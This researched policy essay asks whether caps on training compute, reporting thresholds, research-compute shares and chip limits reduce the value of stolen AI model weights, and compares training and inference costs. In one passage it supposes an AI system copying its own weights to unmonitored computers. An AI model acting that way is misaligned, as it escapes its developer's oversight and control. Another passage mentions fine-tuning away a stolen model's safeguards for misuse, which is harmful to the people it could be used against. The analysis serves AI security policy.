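# Whether limits on training compute reduce the value of stolen AI model weights

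## What a thief gets and what a training limit forbids

Leading AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now cost hundreds of millions of US dollars in data, labour and computing power to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The developer ends up with a file of numbers, the model's weights, which costs very little to copy. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts the size of such files in the range of terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

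Concern about how quickly developers are training ever larger models has led to proposals to cap the computing power used to train a new model, pause training, and monitor chips. If large training runs stop, a stolen model or training method may be worth less. How much less depends on what the thief took and how much further training the thief's plans require.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an announcement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei delayed the main training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, chiefly to improve the security of its weights and its alignment (roughly, how reliably the model behaves as intended). A few days later, the Financial Times reported on how well the leading American AI companies guard their models, using a five-level scale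 from the research organisation RAND (2024). According to Daily Sabah's account of the report, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Level 5 is meant to keep out the most capable state espionage services.

### Weights, methods and the stages of training

An AI model of this kind is a neural network, made up of many simple computing units arranged in layers and joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. Training consists of showing the network examples, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. The weights come from an enormous number of these small adjustments, and nobody writes them by hand.

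Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage. The model learns from a very large body of data, which for a language model is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The *International AI Safety Report* describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model on a comparatively small amount of data, such as a collection of radiological images, to change what it does. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training process rewards good attempts. Post-training used to be a modest addition to pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that since early 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from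 making models larger.

Running a finished model is called inference. The chips combine a user's question with the model's weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights. The same chips can often do both training and inference, and both are measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to change a model's weights, and inference compute is the FLOP used to run it. A training cap forbids training runs above a set amount of compute but does not restrict inference.

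Training methods, the algorithms, data recipes and settings that a developer uses to make a model, are a separate asset. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), calls them algorithmic insights and includes techniques for pretraining, post-training and running models efficiently. These range from ideas that can be explained in a few sentences of conversation to methods that take tens of thousands of lines of code.

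A thief can steal a model's weights without the methods used to train it, or the reverse. In the informal blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that weights reveal the model's architecture (the layout of the network) but probably not much more about how the developer trained it. Banerjee allows one exception, which is that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might repeat trade secrets when asked. The post adds that an attacker capable of stealing the weights has probably taken many of the methods too. One thief may therefore have both, but weights and methods require very different amounts of computing to use.

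Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training technique that steers a model towards answers people prefer. A spy who obtained the technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a model, but the spy's employer could have used it to improve every language model it was able to train from then on.

### The claim and the reply

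The argument that training limits would make a theft less valuable rests on that second kind of benefit. A single model is soon outdated, so for a state or company in a race, the lasting benefit is being able to build the next one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate certain methods above any single model for this reason, but they add that a stolen method is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it. If a rule barred large training runs and also bound the thief, the thief could not use the method at full scale or give the stolen weights long further training. On this argument, stolen assets would lose much of their value because the thief could not use them to build the next model.

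If limits on training compute reduced the value of stolen weights, spies would have less reason to steal from countries that agreed to a pause. This would also weaken the common objection that a rival could steal the leader's work and move ahead while the leader is paused.

The counterargument is that stolen weights already work. RAND focused on protecting weights because they embody everything that went into the model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. Reproducing the weights would take all of these, but someone with a copy needs only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the compute for inference. RAND's figures from 2024 are out of date, but they show how far apart the costs of training and inference were. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation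 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

Two newer works reach the same conclusion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that whoever holds a weight file can run the model, fine-tune it and extract value from it with no further research and development. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, states that copying the weights gives a thief the model's capabilities without having to do the research behind them.

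One step the thief skips is testing. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or may make its training unstable, and small experiments do not always reveal these problems. Developers therefore do validation runs, which are training runs that test whether a method works at the scale where they will use it. These runs can be expensive, and headline cost figures tend to exclude experiments. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in training compute for the final run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the hardware was also used for other models and purposes, but they show that the cost of a final run is a poor guide to the total cost of developing a model.

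When weights are stolen, their owner has already done the validation runs, dropped the methods that failed and kept the ones that worked, and the thief can confirm the result by running the model. Someone who steals a method may know that it worked for its owner, but has no model until a training run succeeds on their own chips with their own data.

The claim and the reply can both be true. The claim is most plausible for methods, and the reply for weights. The remaining disagreement is empirical and concerns how much of what a thief wants to do requires a training run large enough to fall under a limit.

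### Four uses of a theft

A thief can put stolen assets to four broad uses, and they differ in the computing that they need.

1. Run the model. This takes the weights and inference compute, and no training.
2. Adapt the model. The thief fine-tunes the stolen weights, perhaps to remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, or to make it better at a particular job. This takes some training compute, though the training starts from a finished model.
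3. Apply stolen methods in new training. The thief uses the recipe to train a different model. At full scale this can take as much compute as the owner spent, or more.
4. Use the model to make another. The thief may train a new model on the stolen model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities, a technique called distillation. The stolen model can also write training data, or do some of the work of AI researchers. All of these combine inference with training, in proportions that vary widely.

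A limit on training compute does not stop a thief from running a stolen model, but it clearly forbids a full-scale training run with a stolen recipe. Whether it forbids adapting a stolen model or using it to make another depends on where the threshold lies and whether the rule counts the compute that the original owner spent.

### Who might steal, and for what

RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security, the information security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. The lowest class is amateurs, and the middle one includes skilled hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. The highest class is rare operations in which a major state spends heavily on teams that tailor their work to a single target. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not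 be recovered.

Few of these attackers would be after money from ordinary customers. Banerjee doubts that a thief could profit by selling public access to a stolen model, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. The motives that Banerjee takes more seriously are these:

- misuse, after fine-tuning away the safeguards, for purposes such as mass surveillance or weapons development;
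- sale to another state, which might pay $100 million or more, though Banerjee is unsure that the weights would be worth it;
- early access to a model that its developer has not released, above all one that speeds up AI research.

Weights might also be stolen without a buyer or a state being involved. Activists might publish them out of conviction, though Banerjee thinks this very unlikely. An AI system with its own goals might also copy its own weights to computers that its developer does not monitor.

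Comparing these motives with the four uses shows that most require little or no training. Misuse requires running the model and perhaps adapting it. Publication requires no computing by the thief, though later users must supply their own. A training limit could affect early access the most, since the purpose of speeding up AI research is usually to train a better model. Even then, the thief starts by running the stolen model, and the limit matters only when the research leads to a large training run. Banerjee's list is a quick sketch by one writer and offers no evidence about how common each motive is, so it is not enough to determine which motives policymakers should worry about most.

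China, the state that American officials worry about most, has mixed motives for stealing AI. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, testified to a US congressional commission that China had until recently had limited reasons to do so. Lohn saw that changing as models began to give an advantage in hacking. At the time of the testimony, in April 2026, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release, so China could not try it out. Stolen weights, methods or training know-how would also help Chinese industry and weaken American firms in world markets. But Lohn argues that China, unlike the United States, is competing for wide adoption of cheap and freely available models rather than for the most capable model. Its government also distrusts foreign models, which might carry their makers'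 views or hidden triggers.

China also has alternatives to theft. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, and most Chinese developers let anyone download their models. The value of stolen weights is therefore only what they add to options like these.

### An example model

Comparing the four uses requires numbers that companies seldom publish for their leading models, so this section relies on a hypothetical model. It has 1 trillion parameters, here meaning the same thing as weights, which fill one or two terabytes when stored at one or two bytes each. The network has many specialised parts and processes each token with only a few of them, so 50 billion parameters are active for any given token. Its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens.

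A standard rule of thumb gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the chips multiply by each active weight once and add the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per active parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight contributed to the error, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP. For the example model:

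6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a 9 followed by 24 zeros. It covers only the run that produced the model, not the validation runs and other experiments before it.

The largest models of 2026 are bigger than the example model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year, so any fixed total soon looks small. Ratios stay useful for longer. If a thief fine-tunes the example model on a thousandth as many tokens as its developer used, the rule gives a thousandth of the compute, or 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. For a model with ten times as many active parameters and the same numbers of tokens, both totals are ten times larger but the ratio is unchanged. A cap is also easier to judge as a fraction of the compute that went into the stolen model.

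## The kinds of compute limit and how each counts a stolen model

Suppose a thief gives the example model the light fine-tuning worked out above, which takes 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The finished model then has a total of about 9.009 × 10²⁴ FLOP behind it. The original owner supplied nearly all of this, and that part is inherited compute. The thief's total is about a thousand times as large under a rule that counts inherited compute as under one that ignores it.

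According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. Existing laws and proposals mainly cap single training runs, require reports above a compute threshold, restrict how much compute a developer uses for research, or control chips.

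### Caps on a single run

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the text of an agreement that the United States and China would lead. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its aim is to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft sets three limits:

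- a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- a ban on post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP;
- advance reporting of any run above 10²² FLOP, which also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval and does not have to report anything. The main cap is below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues wanted this margin because better methods make a model of any given size more capable each year.

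The example model took nine times as much compute to train as the main cap allows, so no party to the agreement could lawfully train it from scratch. But the thief already has the model, and each limit counts only the compute used in the new run, not the compute already used to train the stolen model. The light fine-tuning falls just under the reporting threshold, so the thief could do it without telling anyone.

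The draft makes a rough allowance for it. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, whatever technique the developer uses. This prevents someone with old weights from describing further training as pretraining and claiming the full 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is instead 10²³ FLOP, about a ninetieth of the compute that went into the example model. However, the articles that define and impose the caps contain no rule for adding up several post-training runs on the same model.

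Scher and colleagues justify the lower cap by pointing to models that anyone can download, but their reasoning also applies to stolen weights. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of their developers had published the weights. Scher and colleagues concede that preventing people from using those models is infeasible, and aim to prevent large modifications instead. Running an existing model remains lawful, and using one to generate training data also appears to fall outside the caps, since the draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights.

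Stolen methods lose more of their value. Above 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the main cap, a developer may use only techniques on an approved list and must show inspectors the training code and data. A thief would therefore have to reveal another company's secret method to use it in a training run that large.

### Reporting thresholds in California and the European Union

A developer that crosses a reporting threshold takes on duties, such as publishing safety documents or testing its models, but may still use as much compute as it likes for training.

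California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to what it calls frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the statute's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative.

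The example model was trained with one-eleventh of the compute needed for SB 53 to apply. If a thief instead steals a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it with a thousandth as much, the result is still a frontier model, because the original run counts. But the law's duties fall on "frontier developers", and the thief is probably not one. A frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and this thief has used only 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A court could read the two definitions together and attribute the original run to the thief, but the words "has used" make that reading less likely.

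SB 53 addresses theft mainly by placing duties on the developers whose weights might be stolen. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

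The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative compute. The provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it adequately secure. The example model's training compute is a tenth below this threshold, and the light fine-tuning adds almost nothing to it. In November 2025, the industry group CCIA complained that a proposed package of amendments did not raise the threshold, which it called outdated (Euronews, 2025). The EU published the final package in July 2026. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the package's changes to the Act as targeted.

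A separate test determines whether someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that they do if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, a third is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 300 times the compute used for the light fine-tuning. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifications above the one-third threshold as exceptional. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

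The compute used to train existing weights therefore has two opposite effects under the EU's rules. A developer who builds on those weights must count it toward the new model's total. But under the one-third test, the more compute the original owner used, the more the developer can use before any duty arises.

The Commission chose a ratio because training on the same amount of data takes more compute when a model has more parameters, so a fixed threshold would be harder on people who modify large models. A ratio makes sense for a company adapting a model it has licensed, but it also makes the rule most lenient for a thief who has stolen the largest model.

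Neither law limits how much anyone runs a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the compute spent running a widely used model can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. It adds that an inference threshold would be difficult to set because developers rarely publish the data.

### Limits on research compute

A cap on the compute used in a single training run lets a developer do any number of smaller runs. A limit on total research compute would count all of those runs together, along with experiments and any models the company runs for its own researchers.

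*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) proposed a version of this for American companies. The government would require each frontier developer to spend at least 70% of its compute serving outside customers. Another 25% would go to safety research, with the code and results published by default. That leaves 5% for everything else, including training. It also suggested a simpler version for emergencies, in which the customers' share rises to 100%. This amounts to a pause, because any chip not serving a customer must stand idle.

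How tight a 5% limit is depends on the size of the company. For a company with 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit of computing capacity, 5% is 5,000 chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, which they call realistic but optimistic, those chips would finish the light fine-tuning in about half an hour and could repeat the example model's entire original run in about three weeks. A share rule slows a large company's research overall, but it does not limit the size of any one run. Under the 100% version, even half an hour of fine-tuning would be unlawful.

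Inherited compute doesn't count under this rule, which covers only what a company's chips are doing now. A company that serves a model to customers is doing what the rule requires, but running the same model for its own engineers uses up part of the 5%. The rule would therefore affect someone who stole a model to speed up AI research, provided that the thief was subject to it, whereas a per-run cap would not.

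The AI Futures Project expects companies to look for ways around the rule. They might stockpile training data before a pause, or have an outside firm generate data with their model and sell it back. The project therefore suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customers' data. Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check how the companies used their chips.

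The project's case for acting without China rests partly on theft. It argues that if American companies advance more slowly, Chinese companies will have worse models and methods to steal, and less capable models to imitate. This differs from the claim that a training limit stops a thief from using what it has stolen. Here the limit applies to the victim, so the thief gets something worse but remains free to use it for further training.

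### Limits on chips

A chip limit restricts hardware regardless of how it is used. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) must be in a declared facility open to inspection. Chips in different places count as one group if fast links connect them or if they work on the same task. Member countries would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, and the governing council could limit how many chips the world makes each year.

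Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to match their training caps. At half their top speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. They could do the arithmetic for the light fine-tuning in just under seven days. Memory might be a greater obstacle, because 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold 1,280 gigabytes and the weights alone fill at least 1,000. That leaves little space for the extra numbers that training has to store.

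A chip limit does not count inherited compute, which matters a lot when the group of chips is small. Repeating the example model's original training run on 16 H100s would take 18 years, but a thief who has the weights doesn't need to repeat it.

Running a model also requires chips, so a chip shortage restricts inference as well as training. The size of the effect depends on where the thief is. In a member country, declared chips may keep running existing models under supervision. A country outside the agreement could not buy new chips from members, but it could still rent monitored chips in a member country over the internet. Scher and colleagues mention banning such rentals as a possible further step.

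### Whether to count inherited compute

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that regulators should count everything a developer spends on a project, including experiments, abandoned versions, and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from. They worry that a narrow count encourages developers to move work into whatever category the rules leave out. They cite the low training cost that DeepSeek reported for V3, which leaves out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model that V3 partly learned from.

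Epoch AI, a research organisation, raised a similar problem in a 2025 essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, so total compute was a fair guide to a model's abilities. Developers have since found that a small amount of later training can make a model much more capable. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI made by giving GPT-4o further training in reasoning. On a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the original pretraining compute, though some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering.

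This is a strong reason not to judge a thief's work by new compute alone. A tenth of the example model's training compute is 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is nine times the post-training cap that Scher and colleagues propose but less than a third of what the European Commission's test allows. A thief could improve a stolen model as much as OpenAI improved GPT-4o and still not count as the stolen model's provider under EU law.

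Counting all inherited compute would also cause problems. The example model already exceeds a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cap would ban any modification of it. Unless regulators granted an exception, even the owner could not correct a fault. The ban would also cover everyone who adapts a large model that its developer has published. Under a reporting threshold, small firms would have to file the same paperwork as the original developer after the slightest change. The Commission decided against this, and treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk.

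A practical objection is also that a later user may not know how much compute went into a model. Casper and colleagues accept this for models that anyone can download. They would leave the original compute out of the count for these models, because development records are often too poor to yield a figure and because everyone has access to the models anyway.

Only the first reason applies to stolen weights. The thief can learn the number of parameters from the file but not the number of training tokens, and the usual formula needs both. The second reason does not apply because most competitors lack the stolen model. Casper and colleagues count what a developer spends, buys or obtains through partnerships, and exempt open resources that it gets for free, but a stolen model fits neither category.

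Under the Commission's guidelines, people who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a fallback allowance of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if that model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. For the example model, the fallback would cut the allowance from 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²², which is still more than the light fine-tuning needs.

A separate, lower limit on later training avoids most of these difficulties. Under SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have created a new covered model. Scher and colleagues propose a post-training cap that works the same way but is far lower. This looks like the most workable option for stolen weights because an inspector only has to measure the run in progress, without knowing the model's history, although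 it still permits light fine-tuning.

The compute used to train a stolen model can also go uncounted. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who trains a new model on an old model's outputs must count the compute used to generate those outputs, unless the data are public, but not the compute used to train the old model. A thief who uses stolen weights this way therefore doesn't have to count the owner's training compute, as they would if they fine-tuned the weights.

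### Who has to obey

SB 53 depends on companies that operate openly and can be fined, and a thief will not file reports. The EU's rules cover foreign companies, but only if they supply a model in the EU or use it there in ways that affect customers or people's rights, so the rules don't cover an intelligence agency that runs stolen weights on its own territory. The AI Futures Project's auditors would work inside American companies, and a Chinese company would have no duty to admit them.

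A compute limit can bind a thief in two ways. An agreement that covers the thief's country can require its government to forbid large training runs by anyone under its authority, including its own agencies. Control of the chips can also limit the thief, and it does not need the thief's consent. Scher and colleagues combine the two. Members accept inspections in return for chips, while countries outside the agreement face a refusal to sell them chips, then sanctions, and as a last resort action to disrupt their projects. The legal text does not solve the separate problem of how well inspectors could detect cheating.

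Even a well-enforced agreement of this kind leaves a gap for stolen models, which are already trained. Scher and colleagues' draft concentrates on training, though they write that governments must also control inference if a model that can cause catastrophic harm just by running already exists. They expect controls on inference to be more invasive. In August 2025 they judged that running the models of the time would not obviously do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. A year later, the AI Futures Project was proposing to keep companies from using their newest models for AI research. The draft is therefore least suited to the theft of a recent and very capable model, which is the kind thieves have most reason to steal.

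The table below shows how each rule applies to the four uses of a theft, assuming the thief is subject to the rule. Adapting means the light fine-tuning, which takes 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Applying stolen methods means a new training run as large as the example model's, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Rule | Does inherited compute count? | Run the model | Adapt it | Apply stolen methods | Use it to make another |
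|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run caps (Scher and colleagues) | No, but later training has a lower cap | Allowed | Allowed without a report | Forbidden | New model capped at 10²⁴ FLOP |
| SB 53 (10²⁶ operations) | Yes for the model, probably not for the person | No limit | No duties | No duties | No duties below the threshold |
| EU AI Act (10²⁵ FLOP) | Yes for the model; for a modifier it raises the allowance | No limit | No provider duties | Allowed; basic provider duties if sold in the EU | Allowed; the stolen model's training compute does not count |
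| 70% for customers, 25% for safety (AI Futures Project) | No | Unlimited for customers; internal use comes out of the 5% | Allowed within the 5% | Allowed within the 5%, but slower | Allowed within the 5%, but slower |
| 100% for customers (AI Futures Project) | No | For customers only | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No more than 16 H100s outside declared sites (Scher and colleagues) | No | Only as much as the chips can handle | About a week, if memory allows | About 18 years | Small models only |

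## Running a stolen model: the part a training limit does not touch

Even under a strict training cap, a thief can run a stolen model if they have electricity, suitable software and chips with enough memory to hold the weights. How many chips and how much power this takes depends on how heavily the thief uses the model.

### What it takes to run the example model

AI chips work quickly only on weights held in their own fast memory. The thief has to load all of the example model's weights into that memory, because each token may need different ones. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the weights take up 1 terabyte, which requires 13 H100s. Using 16 leaves about 280 gigabytes for the intermediate results that the chips store for each conversation in progress.

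Each token then takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter:

2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 10¹¹ FLOP per token

Training took 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token. If N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens, the compute of one training run would produce this many tokens of output:

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

For the example model, that is 90 trillion tokens, three times the number its developer trained it on. It would give a billion people 90,000 tokens each, about the length of a short novel.

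This comparison counts arithmetic operations but not the time they take. Generating text takes longer than training for the same number of operations, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Operators reduce the waiting by handling many conversations at once. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for training, one H100 would process 10,000 tokens a second. The calculations below use a tenth of that speed, or 1,000 tokens a second. Sixteen H100s would then produce about 1.4 billion tokens a day.

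Power is a small problem at this scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, using 1.9 gigawatts of electricity. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per chip, so 16 chips would use about as much electricity as 14 average American homes. The thief also needs serving software to split the weights across the chips and schedule requests. Free software does this for the many models whose developers publish the weights, though adapting it to a stolen model with an unusual architecture would take some engineering work.

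### Ord's argument that weights are worth less to steal

Ord (2025), a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a change in how AI improves was making weights less worth stealing. A developer can get better results by training a model with more compute or by letting it use more compute on each task (inference), for example by reasoning for longer before it answers. As a rule of thumb, Ord treats a tenfold increase in inference compute as worth about a fivefold increase in pretraining compute.

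Ord then supposes that the training compute of leading models stops growing while developers use 100 times as much inference per task. Stealing the weights would save the thief the cost of training such a model, but that cost would fall as training methods and chips improve. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which at the scale of today's leading services would cost far more than the training that the theft avoided.

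The table uses the example model to show how much this depends on scale. It compares a small project with a mass service, first with ordinary answers and then with answers that take 100 times as many tokens. The last column gives the share of training and running compute combined that a thief avoids by stealing the weights.

| Use | Tokens produced | Inference compute | Share of total compute avoided |
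|---|---|---|---|
| Small project | 1 billion | 10²⁰ FLOP | Over 99.99% |
| Small project, 100 times the inference | 100 billion | 10²² FLOP | 99.9% |
| Mass service | 90 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 50% |
| Mass service, 100 times the inference | 9,000 trillion | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1% |

In an appendix to his essay, Ord says that running a model takes more total compute than training it once the model has produced more tokens than it was trained on. For simplicity, he leaves out the factors of 6 and 2. Including them triples the crossover point to the 90 trillion tokens in the table's third row.

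The argument works for the mass service, because a company that needs 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to serve its customers gains little from being spared another 9 × 10²⁴. It fails almost completely for the small project, and Ord later made an exception for such cases. A revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), says only that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. It adds that some kinds of misuse could become more likely, because a thief who needs high performance on only a few tasks can run a great deal of inference on each, which would make more models good enough.

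The same reasoning weakens a training cap, because a thief could get better results from a stolen model without doing any training. By Ord's rule of thumb, running the example model with 100 times the usual inference compute would give results like those of a model trained with 25 times as much compute, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Researchers disagree about how far extra inference can make up for a weaker model. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* replies to Ord by analysing test data, and finds that extra inference brings diminishing returns and that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens. Ord accepts that such plateaus exist but expects developers to keep raising them. OpenAI's o3, for instance, could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. If the plateaus are low, a thief cannot make up for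 a weak model by running it longer, and the weights of a strong model keep more of their value.

Another objection is about what should count as inference scaling. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a bigger job takes more computing just as it takes a person more hours. On this view, inference scaling is a rise in the AI's cost as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same job. If a new model does longer jobs at the same fraction of the human cost, the improvement is in the weights, and a thief gets it by copying them.

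Ord's figures suggest that stolen weights let a thief benefit from spending more on inference. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates two effects of reinforcement learning on a set of hard maths problems. With the amount of reasoning held fixed, the training raised the score by 6 percentage points. It also taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points at 30 times the cost per use. Ord credits inference with 82% of the gain, but the ability to use long reasoning comes from training and is stored in the weights. A thief who takes them can spend more on inference for the tasks that justify it.

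### Serving millions of people

Few organisations have enough chips to run a mass service. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for inference in 2025 and the rest for research and training. OpenAI had around a billion users, or roughly 1,200 for each H100-equivalent used for inference. A thief who wanted to offer the same service would need about 850,000 H100-equivalents, regardless of what the weights had cost.

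Some Chinese companies have built good models but lacked the hardware to run them well. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, it had to acknowledge within days that the service was very slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a launch to avoid the same problem. Both companies were limited by hardware even though they had full rights and access to their own weights. Publishing the weights helped because foreign firms with better access to chips could then run the models for customers.

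Offering a stolen model on a public service could expose the theft. Banerjee notes that a developer could train its model to respond in a recognisable way to a secret passphrase. The developer could then identify a stolen copy on a public service by typing in the phrase. A state that wanted to keep its theft secret would do better to run the model on its own chips, for its own staff.

Governments can also use a model at very large scale. If an army or intelligence service had the example model read a billion documents a day, at 1,000 tokens each, the work would occupy about 12,000 H100s around the clock, assuming each chip processes 1,000 tokens a second. If the model reasoned at length about each document and used 100 times as many tokens, the work would take 1.2 million H100s. That many chips is far beyond the reach of most states, and Ord's argument applies to such a user as much as to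 a company.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do without further training

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, is the best public evidence of how much a finished model can be worth to people who only run it. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software, which they could do without training anything. The first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

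The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills in controlled conditions. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest short exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

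Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. For a model the size of the example model, that takes 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of its training compute. The ten attempts total a billion tokens, the size of the small project in the table above, and 16 H100s could produce them in about 17 hours. A model with ten times as many active parameters would need more memory and ten times the compute, but that would still be a tiny fraction of the compute its developer used to train it.

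AISI gave other models the same token budget, which helps to separate the value of the weights from the value of inference. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Using as many tokens did not let the older model catch up (though a token may take more compute to produce with one model than with the other). Inference also mattered, since Mythos Preview was still improving when its budget ran out. Someone who held the weights could have gone further by paying for more inference.

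The simulated networks were easier than real targets because they had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. In AISI's initial tests, Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial plant. The version that Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

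Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about two skills. One is exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of this skill, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of it.

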